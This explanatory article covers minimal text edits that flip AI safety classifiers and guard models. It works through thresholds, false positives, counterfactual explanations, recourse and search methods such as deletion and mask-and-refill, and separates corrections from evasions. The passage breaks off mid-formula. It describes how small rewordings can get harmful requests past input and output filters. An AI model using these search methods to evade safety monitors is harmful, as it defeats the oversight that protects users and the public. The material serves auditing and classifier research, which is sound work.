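# Minimal plausible edits that flip AI safety classifiers and content monitors

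## Safety classifiers, thresholds and counterfactual edits

A safety classifier is a model that labels text, media or actions as allowed or disallowed under a policy. Chatbot companies run these classifiers on users' messages and on the chatbot's replies before sending them, and social platforms run them on posts. A small change in wording sometimes reverses the label, which is called a flip. A flip can unblock a harmless question that was blocked by mistake, but it can also let a harmful request through. Researchers can measure how small the change can be and how natural the edited text still sounds. Much of the method comes from work on automated decisions such as loan refusals, where applicants want to know what would have had to be different for the bank to approve the loan.

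### Where the classifiers sit

The simplest arrangement uses an input filter to screen the prompt before a language model responds, and an output filter to screen the reply, either whole or piece by piece as it appears. A safety classifier used this way is called a guard model. The technical report *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, credits Llama Guard with introducing the standard design in 2023, in which a language model receives a text and a list of risk categories and outputs a label. Later guard models extended this design. WildGuard's developers also aimed to handle adversarial prompts and detect refusals. Qwen3Guard added a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe, and has a version that monitors a reply token by token.

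A language model that works as an agent sends emails, edits files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. Some guard models screen these actions and can check each call before it runs. Mistakes do more harm here than in a chat window, because a wrongly blocked call may leave a job half finished and a wrongly approved one may delete something that nobody can restore.

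Platform moderation is the older use of safety classifiers. The classifier labels a user's post or comment, and the platform may then remove it, reduce its visibility or queue it for human review. The author often learns little beyond the outcome.

When a classifier blocks one model from answering, another model can answer instead. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model answer whenever a classifier fired. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes these safeguards as conservatively tuned, so they sometimes catch harmless requests, and reports that they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both justified and mistaken triggers, so it is only an upper bound on the share of sessions with a mistaken trigger.

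### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A safety classifier usually computes a score for the text, commonly between 0 and 1, and blocks the text if the score reaches a threshold the operator has chosen. When the classifier is built from a language model, the score is typically the probability that the model assigns to the label "unsafe".

A simple example is a toy filter that starts from a bias of −2.0 and adds a weight for certain words: +2.6 for "kill", −0.2 for "process", −0.1 for "python" and 0 for everything else. The total, s, is the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that the text is disallowed, and 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts it to a score between 0 and 1. The common programming question "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" has a total of −2.0 + 2.6 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3 and a score of 0.57, so the filter blocks it at a threshold of 0.5.

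The block is a mistake, because "kill" is the ordinary term for stopping a running program. A text's true label is the one it gets when the policy is applied correctly, whatever the classifier outputs. A false positive is a text that the classifier blocks although its true label is "allowed", like this question. A false negative is a text that the classifier allows although it should be blocked. The toy filter produces a false negative whenever a threat contains none of its three listed words, because the sum stays at −2.0 and the resulting score of 0.12 is too low to block the text.

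The score margin is the distance between the score and the threshold. For the programmer's question it is 0.07, or 0.3 in log-odds, since a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0. An operator could let the question through by raising the threshold instead of editing the text. At a threshold of 0.6 the question passes, while a text whose only listed word is "kill" (sum 0.6, score 0.65) remains blocked. At 0.7 that text passes too, which is a false negative if it is a threat. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a classifier with better scores.

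Real guard models face the same trade-off at much lower error rates. Averaged over seven public prompt benchmarks, the smaller of the two HaloGuard models blocked 4.3% of harmless prompts (false positives) and let through 9.5% of harmful ones (false negatives). The larger model cut the false positive rate to 3.5%. Its developers reviewed the remaining failures and concluded that most of the apparent misses were mislabelled benchmark items. They were judging their own product, but wrong labels do make measured error rates less reliable.

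Rates like these can look better than they feel to users, because most traffic is harmless. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful and that the smaller HaloGuard model keeps its benchmark rates. It would block about 90 harmful prompts and about 426 harmless ones, so more than four-fifths of the blocked prompts would be harmless. The share of harmful prompts here is hypothetical, and live traffic differs from benchmarks, but when harmful prompts are rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most blocked prompts are harmless.

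According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately accepted many false positives by launching the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It reasoned that a missed request in that field could be catastrophic and that the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months. The blocked region included what it calls a safety margin, a band of content that is very likely benign but sits near the boundary. This differs from the score margin, which is a property of a single text. In August 2026 the company rewrote the rules that define the classifier's task, specified benign uses in detail, retrained the classifier on new data and moved the boundary. Biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic was less exact about false negatives, stating that the new classifier would still generally trigger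 on harmful and dual-use research content. Fewer blocks help users with benign questions, such as those about their lab results, but the drop alone does not show that the classifier improved, since a higher threshold would also have reduced blocks.

By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), disclosed the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. This pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model, which Lotz (2026) reports from the same essay in *Anthropic CEO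 reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The quoted passage gives no error rates, so it is unclear from the passage whether the classifiers missed too much, blocked too much, or both.

### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

An error rate describes a classifier over thousands of texts, but someone whose message was blocked wants to know what in that message caused the block and what would have avoided it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to answer such questions without explaining the model's internals. In their example, a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's income is £30,000, and would have offered it if the income had been £45,000. In general, a counterfactual explanation states which variables' values led to the classifier's score and which other values would have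 led to a different score, with everything else unchanged. The ideal explanation changes as little as possible.

Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time. They had lenders and European data protection law in mind, but they also cite earlier work on content filtering. In 2013, David Martens and Foster Provost explained why a classifier had labelled a web page "adult" by finding words whose removal would undo the label. Wachter and colleagues objected that this technique could not easily be extended to adding words. That limitation matters for text because adding a phrase of context is often the most natural way to make an innocent purpose clear.

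A counterfactual explanation is true of the classifier but incomplete. If swapping "kill" for "stop" unblocks the programmer's question, the toy filter's decision on that question depended on "kill", but the swap doesn't show whether the other words mattered. "Process" and "python" both lower the score, and an explanation that mentions only "kill" leaves that out. Wachter and colleagues make the same point about race in automated decisions. A counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that race affected the decision, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part. They therefore suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, even when one of them is the closest.

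Recourse adds the person to the picture. It is a change that someone can actually make to obtain a different decision. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, separate variables that a person can act on, such as income, from those that a person cannot, such as age. For a person with features x whom the model has refused, they look for the cheapest action a that changes the decision:

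minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here f is the classifier, +1 is the outcome the person wants, and A(x) is the set of actions open to that person. The authors call the set of solutions a flipset. In their hypothetical case, a refused applicant could cut the number of credit cards from five to three, reduce a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

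The set A(x) is the main difference from the earlier proposal. Ustun and colleagues point out that without it, a search may recommend a change the person can't make, and failing to find an action doesn't prove that none exists. For linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the toy filter does, their solver either finds the easiest action or certifies that none exists. It took less than a tenth of a second in their credit-scoring experiments. They also note that a person may have recourse at one threshold but not at a stricter one, so the operator who sets the threshold also determines who has recourse.

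Their simplest guarantee holds for text but is nearly useless there. A linear classifier gives everyone recourse if it uses only features that people can alter and does not give every input the same verdict. The toy filter meets both conditions, since a writer can change any word, including the words that carry the question. But someone with a frozen program cannot usefully change what they need to ask, just as a person cannot easily change their age. A set A(x) for text therefore has to hold the writer's purpose fixed, even though no column in a table marks it as immutable.

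### The smallest edit as a minimisation

Both ideas lead to the same search: find the nearest input that gets the other verdict. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes the problem in a standard form, which for a safety classifier reads:

minimise over x′: d(x, x′) + λ · loss(f(x′), desired verdict)

The original text is x, and x′ is a candidate edit. The distance d(x, x′) measures how much they differ, for instance by counting changed words. The classifier's output for x′ is f(x′), and the loss is a penalty that shrinks as this output approaches the desired verdict. The number λ sets how heavily the loss counts relative to the distance.

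For the toy filter, let d be the number of changed words, and let the loss be 0 if the filter allows the text and 1 if it blocks it. Leaving the programmer's question unchanged gives an objective of 0 + λ. Replacing "kill" with "stop" brings the sum to −2.3 and the score to 0.09, so the filter allows the text and the objective is 1. Replacing all eleven words with unlisted ones also gets the text allowed, but the objective is 11. The one-word swap therefore has the lowest objective when λ is above 1, while a smaller λ favors leaving the question unchanged and blocked. This is why Wachter and colleagues raise λ step by step until the result is close enough to the target.

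The swap is a minimal edit, the smallest change that flips the verdict under a stated distance measure and set of allowed edits. Its size, one word, is the edit margin. The score margin does not determine the edit margin. For example, a text whose only listed word is "kill" scores 0.65, twice as far above the threshold as the programmer's question, but one substitution also flips its verdict.

The closest counterfactual depends heavily on the distance measure d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades and asked what changes would bring a student up to an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. When they measured distance as the plain sum of squared changes and forced the race variable to keep a valid value, the closest counterfactual had an impossible grade-point average of 8.4 and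 an exam score of 20.6. Changes in grade-point average added little to this distance because the variable has a small numerical range. After they rescaled each variable by its spread, the counterfactual for the same network had a grade-point average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

Counting words has a similar weakness, as four versions of the programmer's question show.

| Text | Sum | Score | Verdict at 0.5 |
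|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a python process running in the background? | 0.3 | 0.57 | blocked |
| How do I stop a python process running in the background? | −2.3 | 0.09 | allowed |
| How do I a python process running in the background? | −2.3 | 0.09 | allowed |
| How do I start a python process running in the background? | −2.3 | 0.09 | allowed |

Each of the last three versions is one word away from the first, and the filter scores them identically. Hardly anyone would send the version with the missing verb, so whether it qualifies as a minimal edit depends on whether the rules require text that a real person might write. Plenty of people would send the version with "start", but it asks for the opposite, so it also matters whether an edit preserves the meaning. The programmer can use a rewording only if it does. When the original request really was harmful, whether the classifier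 was wrong to let the edited text through depends on whether the text still means the same.

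## Whether the edited text is still harmful

A search for the smallest edit can find one that changes the classifier's verdict, but someone still has to judge whether the edited text is harmful. The same problem arises with images, because the minimisation behind counterfactual explanations also produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. Typically, the change to a picture is too faint for a person to see, yet the classifier confidently names the wrong object.

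### One search, two uses

*Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) derives the same formula for counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. Deep-learning researchers had used that formula since 2014 to expose a weakness in their models. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but thought adversarial examples still differed in two ways. They relied on unsuitable distance measures, which spread tiny changes over many variables, and the altered images fell outside the space of real images.

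Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Other researchers had fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, which is the sparsest possible change but explains nothing. Altered images also still fool classifiers after someone prints them and photographs the print, so they can occur in the real world. Browne and Swift argue that the difference lies in semantics, the relation between a sign and what it stands for. An applicant knows what "income" means and can act on an explanation that mentions it, but can do little with an explanation about the redness of one pixel.

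Browne and Swift class single characters, like pixels, as raw data, but whole words carry meaning, and swapping "kill" for "stop" does explain why the toy filter blocked the text. But understanding an edit doesn't settle whether the edited text is harmful, since a reworded threat can still be a threat. Freiesleben gives an example from lending in which an applicant gets the loan by claiming two more pets than she owns. "Number of pets" is as clear a variable as "salary", but she has still deceived the bank.

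Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two kinds of method give the same answer. They assume that the score is linear, at least near the input: f(x) = w·x + b, with weights w and the decision boundary at f(x) = 0. To reach a target score s, the method of Wachter and colleagues then moves x by

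δ = (s − f(x)) / (λ + ‖w‖²) · w

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ in this version multiplies the distance instead of the loss. DeepFool, a well-known attack on image classifiers, moves x by −f(x)/‖w‖² · w. Both moves point along w and can differ only in length. If the target is the boundary itself (s = 0) and λ is such that the counterfactual lands exactly on it, the two moves are identical. An attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner moves x by c · w, and it also coincides for the right value of the constant c.

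For other settings, Pawelczyk and colleagues derive an upper limit on the distance between the explanation and the attack. The limit shrinks as f(x) approaches the target, so the two are most alike for inputs already close to the boundary. It is looser where the weights are large, as they were for a dataset of census incomes. The team also used census and bail data to compare which variables each method changed most. Methods of the same family, such as two that follow the model's gradient or two that use a generative model to stay near realistic data, had average rank correlations of 0.90 to 1.00. Between families, the correlation fell as low as 0.63. The team asks whether the similarity means decision makers are "tricking their own models by issuing counterfactual explanations".

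All of this concerns tables of numbers and applies only loosely to text, as the toy filter shows. Its weights are 2.6, −0.2 and −0.1, so ‖w‖² is 6.81, and the programmer's question has f(x) = 0.3. The shortest move onto the boundary lowers the count of "kill" from 1 to about 0.89 and raises the counts of "process" and "python" very slightly. Word counts in real text are whole numbers, so a search over text has to replace "kill" entirely, which lowers f(x) to −2.3.

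### What the true label adds

Freiesleben looks for a difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples that doesn't depend on how anyone wants to use them. He imagines a digit classifier that is right about every image that has a correct answer. This classifier still has counterfactuals. For example, the nearest alternative to an image of a 3 might be a similar-looking image of a 9, which the classifier correctly calls a 9. But it has no adversarial examples, because nobody can fool it. The two concepts must therefore differ, even though the same formula finds instances of both.

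On his account, an adversarial example has to be misclassified, while a counterfactual can be classified correctly or incorrectly. He adds a smaller difference, which is that a counterfactual has to be as close to x as possible, while an adversarial example only has to lie within a chosen distance ε of x.

The looser limit suits an attacker, who loses little by changing slightly more than necessary and may gain a more reliable attack. But unnecessary changes can make an explanation misleading. Suppose someone unblocks the programmer's question by replacing "kill" with "stop" and "running" with "working". The filter gives "running" no weight, but a reader would conclude that both words had caused the block.

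*Counterfactual Training* (2026), which describes a way to train models on their own counterfactuals, explicitly departs from Freiesleben's misclassification criterion and returns to the older definition of an adversarial example as a barely perceptible, deliberate perturbation. This definition is convenient during training because nobody has to label the altered inputs. It works for photographs, where a change too faint to see leaves the object as it was, but in text an edit as small as inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a request. Freiesleben's criterion is more useful for a safety classifier, but it is harder to apply. He concedes that true labels are often costly or unknown, and that the usual search methods find misclassified inputs more or less by accident.

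### Four kinds of flip

With the true label of both texts in hand, an auditor can sort flips that look identical in a log of verdicts.

| Case | True label, before → after | Verdict, before → after | Where the classifier errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | disallowed → allowed | blocked → allowed | nowhere |
| Evasion | disallowed → disallowed | blocked → allowed | on the edited text |
| Relief | allowed → allowed | blocked → allowed | on the original |
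| False alarm | allowed → allowed | allowed → blocked | on the edited text |

The toy filter provides an example of a correction. "I will kill you" has a sum of 0.6 and a score of 0.65, so the filter blocks it. Changing "kill" to "call" removes the threat and lowers the score to 0.12. The classifier was right both times, and the short edit margin is not a defect, because the policy prohibits the first sentence and allows the second.

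A small edit that turns a blocked text into an allowed one is a correction if it removes the harm and an evasion if the harm remains. The log entry is the same in both cases, so an audit that reports only how many blocked texts it flipped mixes the classifier's successes with its failures.

An edit counts as relief if it gets a blocked harmless question through the filter, as when a programmer replaces "kill", the ordinary technical verb, with "stop" and the score falls from 0.57 to 0.09. The reverse edit counts as a false alarm because it gets a passing harmless question blocked. Both result from the same fault, which is that the filter gives different verdicts to two versions of one harmless question. Which label an audit records depends on the version the auditor started from.

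Other combinations are possible, such as an edit that adds harm to a harmless text, which the classifier then correctly blocks. Under Freiesleben's definition, evasions and false alarms are adversarial examples if the edit is small enough. Corrections and relief are not, because the edited text is classified correctly. The relief row also includes harmless edits that don't help the user, such as the version of the question with "start".

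### Improvement and gaming

Research on recourse also distinguishes correction from evasion. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) separate acceptance, where the model's decision changes, from improvement, where the underlying fact changes. They describe a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may get past the model but is just as infectious as before, while vaccination lowers the actual risk. Changing the prediction without changing the fact is called gaming.

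The recourse problem of Ustun and colleagues looked for the cheapest action that the model would accept. König and colleagues replace the model's verdict in the constraint with the real state of affairs:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to P(Y = 1 after do(a), given x) ≥ γ

Y is the true state, with 1 as the good outcome, and do(a) means that the person carries out action a. The threshold γ is the confidence in improvement that the person asks for. If the predictor remains accurate after people have acted, the chance of acceptance is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t), where t is the decision threshold. For example, asking for 95% confidence when t = 0.5 guarantees at least a 90% chance of acceptance.

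In simulations where gaming the model was easy, ordinary counterfactual explanations produced improvement rates close to zero. In one simulation, a model predicted programming skill partly from activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Under the standard methods, every rejected applicant was advised to tune their profile, for example by adding more commits (recorded code changes). Under the improvement-focused method, the advice was to get a degree or gain experience, which takes far more effort. That method also requires at least a causal graph of the situation, and König and colleagues acknowledge that such graphs are rarely available.

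Gaming tends not to last, either. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when many applicants follow the advice and the operator then refits the model on data that include them. In a setting built on real college data, the acceptance rate of applicants who had followed standard recourse fell by nearly 80% after the refit, while the rate for those who had followed improvement-focused advice stayed the same. By analogy, an operator should be able to block a popular evasive wording by retraining the safety classifier on correctly labelled traffic. A harmless rewording is more likely to keep passing after retraining, because its correct label matches the verdict it received.

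Correction corresponds to improvement and evasion to gaming, but relief doesn't fit this scheme well. The programmer's question was harmless from the start, so it already satisfies the constraint without any edit. The improvement-focused method would therefore recommend changing nothing, and the filter would go on blocking the question. König and colleagues partly foresee the problem by treating recourse and contesting as separate goals. In their example, someone is refused entry to an event because the model has picked up a spurious link between Covid risk and country of origin. This person needs an explanation that reveals the model's reasoning, since there is nothing about them to improve. König and colleagues also say in a footnote that gaming isn't necessarily bad. Swapping "kill" for "stop" is gaming in the technical sense, but it doesn't seem to wrong anyone.

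Whether an edit removes the harm also depends on whether the policy prohibits content or intent. Rewriting a text can remove prohibited content, but someone who rewrites a request while still wanting the same thing has only hidden a prohibited intent. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) handles this by giving each conversation two labels per category, one for intent and one for content. A user who asks a chatbot for a defamatory message about a coworker shows harassing intent even if the chatbot refuses. A user who asks for a summary of a forum thread may get harassing content without having intended any. An edit can therefore fix a violation under the content label while hiding one under the intent label, so an auditor has to say which label the policy is about.

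### When labellers disagree

The four cases require each text to have a true label. Freiesleben allows that some inputs have none, for instance because experts can't agree on one. By his definition, such an input cannot be an adversarial example. On this view, some flips of a safety classifier are neither corrections nor evasions.

Minimal edits probably run into this problem more often than ordinary traffic does, because they tend to stop soon after crossing the classifier's threshold. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for borderline prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. An ensemble of classifiers had given each prompt a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. On prompts that more than one person labelled, agreement on safe versus harmful reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.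 The new labels matched the dataset's own for only 72% of prompts, and the mismatches were concentrated among adversarial prompts. Most disagreements between labellers were small, though. They used a four-point scale, and when they differed, it was usually by one point, without disagreeing on whether the prompt was safe or harmful.

Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, argue that when two models from different vendors read the same short definition and disagree, the written policy has a gap. They replaced paragraph-length definitions with documents that specify how to label edge cases one by one, and the document for harassment runs to over 300 lines. Given such a document for non-violent crime, three human annotators still failed to agree on intent in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three language models. On a large set of real chatbot conversations, the long documents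 cut disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57 relative to a paragraph. This doesn't show that the labels are correct, because Berlin and Swanda had refined the documents by patching whatever made models disagree, so more agreement would be expected even on the new data used for the test. However, the models' labels also came closer to the rulings of human experts than they had under shorter definitions.

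A better policy document can't settle every dispute, because people don't all disagree for the same reason. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons. An annotator may have misunderstood the task, the policy may be ambiguous, or people may hold different values. To tell these apart, the researchers built Annotator Policy Models, which are small, readable models that each imitate one annotator's labels.

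GPT-4o first listed the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and chatbot replies. Merging near-duplicates and related terms ("bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition") left 483 concepts. An automatic step marks which concepts occur in a text, about ten on average. A simple model then learns how a given annotator's verdicts depend on those concepts. It either adds up weights that can only count towards "unsafe" or applies rules such as "substances and drug consumption methods". A text with no incriminating concepts counts as safe.

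The headline result is an accuracy above 80% in predicting language models' labels, but some of the detailed figures are lower. Across five language-model annotators, accuracy ranged from 71% to 83% on the part of BeaverTails about drugs and weapons, and from 74% to 80% on WildGuardMix. It reached 90% or slightly more only for BeaverTails' original human labels. For comparison, any two of the five annotators disagreed on 10–20% of the BeaverTails texts.

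The team used counterfactual edits to test whether a policy model had found the annotator's actual reasons or had only learned to imitate the labels. They took texts that an annotator had labelled unsafe and identified the concepts that drove the policy model's predictions. GPT-4o then made a minimal change to each text, meant to reverse the policy model's prediction, and the annotator labelled the result. If the prediction changed but the annotator's label didn't, the policy model had relied on the wrong features. The edits changed a large share of the annotator's labels from unsafe to safe, and the policy model and the annotator agreed on most of the edited texts.

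Many of these edits were genuine corrections. One changed instructions for sending someone a bomb into instructions for sending a gift. Others removed the names of chemicals or made instructions less specific, which reduces harm, though it is harder to judge by how much. But sometimes the editor only added a disclaimer. The test measures only whether the annotator's verdict changes, so if the annotator accepts such a text, it counts as a success for the policy model, even though an auditor would have to count it as an evasion. In the published examples GPT-4o was both the editor and the annotator, so any blind spot would affect both roles.

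The researchers then studied human ratings, using a dataset in which 123 annotators each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. Some annotators misread the task and marked conversations unsafe because the user's message was harmful, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's reply. Others found questions the policy did not answer, such as whether changing the subject is an adequate response to a harmful remark. Ratings also differed between groups. College-educated annotators labelled a suggestion of tea for a cough as unsafe, apparently because it could pass for medical advice, while annotators with a high-school education or less labelled it safe. The researchers do not claim that education caused the difference. The policy models can show which concepts are associated with disagreement, but not why people disagree.

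### Labelling an edited text

For auditors, the disclaimer edits are the most practical warning in this work. Whoever labels the edited text should be independent of whoever produced it, and should not know the classifier's verdict or which version is the original. Otherwise the audit may measure how persuasive the edit is instead of whether the text is still harmful.

When independent labellers still disagree, a majority vote usually decides the label, which discards information that an auditor needs. Some recent datasets keep that information. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset for guard models that handle images and text, combines the verdicts of three judge models into a five-level label. The outer levels, safe and unsafe, require a unanimous verdict, and the three levels between them mark disagreement. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a family of Polish-language safety classifiers, is trained on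 the percentage of annotators who put a text in a category. The paper omits agreement statistics on the ground that they presume a single correct label.

For evaluation, though, Bielik Guard uses yes-or-no labels, and a text belongs to a category if at least 60% of annotators said so. The true label therefore has its own threshold. If six of ten annotators call a post hateful, an edit that changes the mind of one of those six takes the post out of the category. If the same edit flips the classifier's verdict, the evaluation counts the new verdict as correct, even though nine of the ten annotators haven't changed their minds.

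The right response to a disagreement between labellers depends on its cause. If some labellers misread the task, the auditor can clarify the instructions and collect their labels again. If the policy doesn't cover the case, whoever owns the policy should make a ruling. That ruling has to apply to the original text as well as the edited one, because the original may have been harmless too, in which case the edit corrected a false positive rather than evading detection. Labellers who disagree about values will often still disagree after both steps, and an auditor who then chooses between them is setting policy.

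If some texts remain disputed, the evasion rate can be reported as a range. Suppose an auditor starts with 100 blocked texts that everyone agrees are harmful and finds small edits that unblock 40 of them. Three labellers unanimously call 22 of the edited texts harmless and 6 harmful, and they split on the other 12. The evasion rate is then between 6% and 18%. If two of the three labellers call 7 of the 12 harmful, a majority vote would give 13%, but more than half of that figure would rest on two-to-one votes. If 8 of the 12 depend on a single question the policy had left open, and the policy's owner rules such texts harmless without changing the label of any original, the range narrows to between 6% and 10%. The last 4 texts stay in the report as disputed.

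## How minimal edits to text are found

There are too many possible edits to find the smallest one by trying them all, starting with the shortest. Suppose each of the eleven words in the programmer's question has 50 possible substitutes. There are 550 ways to swap one word, 137,500 to swap two, about 20.6 million to swap three and about 2.1 billion to swap four. If the classifier can check 100 edits a second, the three-word swaps would take more than two days and the four-word swaps about eight months, even without counting insertions and changes of word order. Practical methods therefore try only a small fraction of the possible edits. They differ in how they choose which edits to try and in how much access to the classifier they need.

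### Removing evidence

The oldest of these methods only deletes words. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost studied classifiers that keep advertisements off objectionable web pages, where a customer may want to know why a page was flagged. They define an explanation as a set of words on the page such that deleting all of them changes the label but deleting only some does not. One explanation for the label "adult" had six words, including "welcome". The word seemed odd at first, but adult sites often greet visitors with a notice asking them to confirm their age.

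The search first deletes each word on its own and records the score. If no single deletion flips the label, it keeps the most promising one, tries deleting each remaining word as well, and continues in the same way. It needs only the classifier's scores, so it works on any model that returns them. For a linear classifier such as the toy filter, it always finds the smallest set of words whose deletion flips the label. For other classifiers, it stops after a fixed number of rounds and may find no such set, or one that includes unnecessary words.

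In *A Comparison of Instance-Level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020) tested how much the cut-off matters. Their alternative, LIME-C, estimates the importance of every feature, then deletes from the top of the ranking. On three text datasets, both searches succeeded for nearly every document, typically by deleting one or two words. On a nonlinear model that predicted people's gender from their Facebook likes, the original search found a set of at most 30 likes for 70% of people, while LIME-C found one for 94%. The original search therefore missed an existing set for at least 23% of people. It tends to fail when no single deletion moves the score, because it then picks its next step at random.

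Deletion can't identify words to add, as Wachter and colleagues objected, and it leaves broken sentences. These hardly affect a classifier that only counts words, but a guard model built from a language model processes words in order, so the gap itself may change its output.

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, adapt evidence removal to language models to find which part of a prompt led a model to give, say, a toxic reply. They treat the model and the classifier that scores its reply as a single system. They mostly replace words with underscores rather than deleting them, to show that something was there. The replaced pieces can also be sentences or whole documents. The same prompt can produce a toxic reply on one run and a harmless one on the next, so an edit has to be judged by how much it changes the probability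 of a toxic reply.

### Masking and refilling

Another family of methods removes words and fills the gaps with new ones. MiCE (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2021, *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*) first trains an editor, a language model that fills in missing passages. During training, the method hides the words that most influence the classifier, and the editor learns to restore them from the remaining text and the label. To produce an edit, the method again hides influential words but gives the editor the target label. The editor generates 15 fillings, and the classifier scores them. A binary search adjusts the share of hidden words, between 0% and 55%, to find a low share that still flips the label. The method keeps the three best candidates and repeats the process for up to three rounds, stopping once an edit flips the label.

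For the programmer's question, such a method would probably mask "kill" and generate a replacement that fits the label "allowed". Either "stop" or "start" would work, because the method has the target label but no information about what the programmer wants.

MiCE finds the influential words from the classifier's gradients, which measure how the score responds to small changes in the numbers representing each word. It therefore needs the model's weights. A company has these for its own guard model, and anyone can get them for an open-weight one, but a user who sees only a model's verdicts does not have them. The method doesn't guarantee a flip. It flipped all of the film reviews that Ross and colleagues tried, changing 17% of the words on average, and 92% of the multiple-choice reading questions, changing 33%.

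In one control experiment, they skipped the editor's training. The method still flipped the classifier's label on 99.5% of the film reviews, but it changed 36% of the words. The classifier and the reviews were the same, so the larger edits came from a worse search. An auditor using the untrained editor would have reported an edit margin twice as large and might have called the classifier more robust.

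### Rewriting toxic posts

Mask-and-refill methods can also remove harm. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, used one called TIGTEC to rewrite toxic comments so that they keep whatever else the author was saying. TIGTEC hides and replaces influential words step by step, follows several partial rewrites at once, and looks for the text x′ with the lowest value of

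0.3 · d(x, x′) − p(non-toxic | x′)

where p is the classifier's probability that the new text is non-toxic, and d is a distance based on sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

The team tried three ways of finding the influential words. One uses only the classifier's scores, another uses gradients, and the third uses the model's internal attention weights. The choice made little difference. On DynaHate, a set of hateful comments that are hard for classifiers to detect, the success rate with the same steering classifier stayed between 82% and 84%. Someone without access to a model's internals can therefore do about as well, but needs more computation.

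The experiments covered 1,644 toxic texts from three datasets. One toxicity classifier steered the search and a different one judged the results, alongside those of three purpose-built detoxifiers. These are the figures for DynaHate:

| Method | Judged non-toxic | Similarity to original | Perplexity relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| CondBERT | 92.3% | 68.8% | 1.37 |
| ParaGeDi | 89.9% | 71.2% | 0.43 |
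| Counterfactual search (TIGTEC) | 82.9% | 86.4% | 1.24 |
| MaRCo | 70.2% | 68.4% | 0.70 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so a value above 1 means that the rewrite reads less naturally than the original. On all three datasets, the counterfactual search stayed closest to the original and CondBERT removed the most toxicity. Five people also ranked the rewrites of 20 texts from each dataset by toxicity. They ranked CondBERT's rewrites as the least toxic on two datasets, and on the third they saw no difference between the counterfactual search, MaRCo and ParaGeDi. These rankings don't show whether even the best rewrite was acceptable.

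The second classifier still labeled 17% of the counterfactual rewrites on DynaHate toxic. Some of these labels may be wrong, but a search that stops once one classifier labels the text non-toxic can also stop too early. Bhan and colleagues warn that an unreliable steering classifier will pass texts that are still toxic, and that a dishonest user could use a detoxifier to disguise a toxic text as clean.

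Bhan and colleagues also found that the first rewrite often changed more than it needed to. In their example, it replaced a swear word and also changed "you" to "they". They measured how much each change contributed and used the results to guide a second search. This improved the word-level closeness score by almost 5% on DynaHate and by 1–2% on the other two datasets.

### Searching with several kinds of edit

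A mask-and-refill editor has to be trained for its task, and what it learned there limits what it proposes. Gilo and Markovitch (2024), in *A General Search-Based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, treat the problem more like route planning. The starting point is the original text, each step changes it slightly, and the destination is any text with the desired label. A step can delete a word, insert one, let a language model replace one, or swap in a word that is typical of the target class. For reviews, it can also replace a word with its opposite. The search always continues from the text with the lowest value of

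(1 − w) · g + w · h

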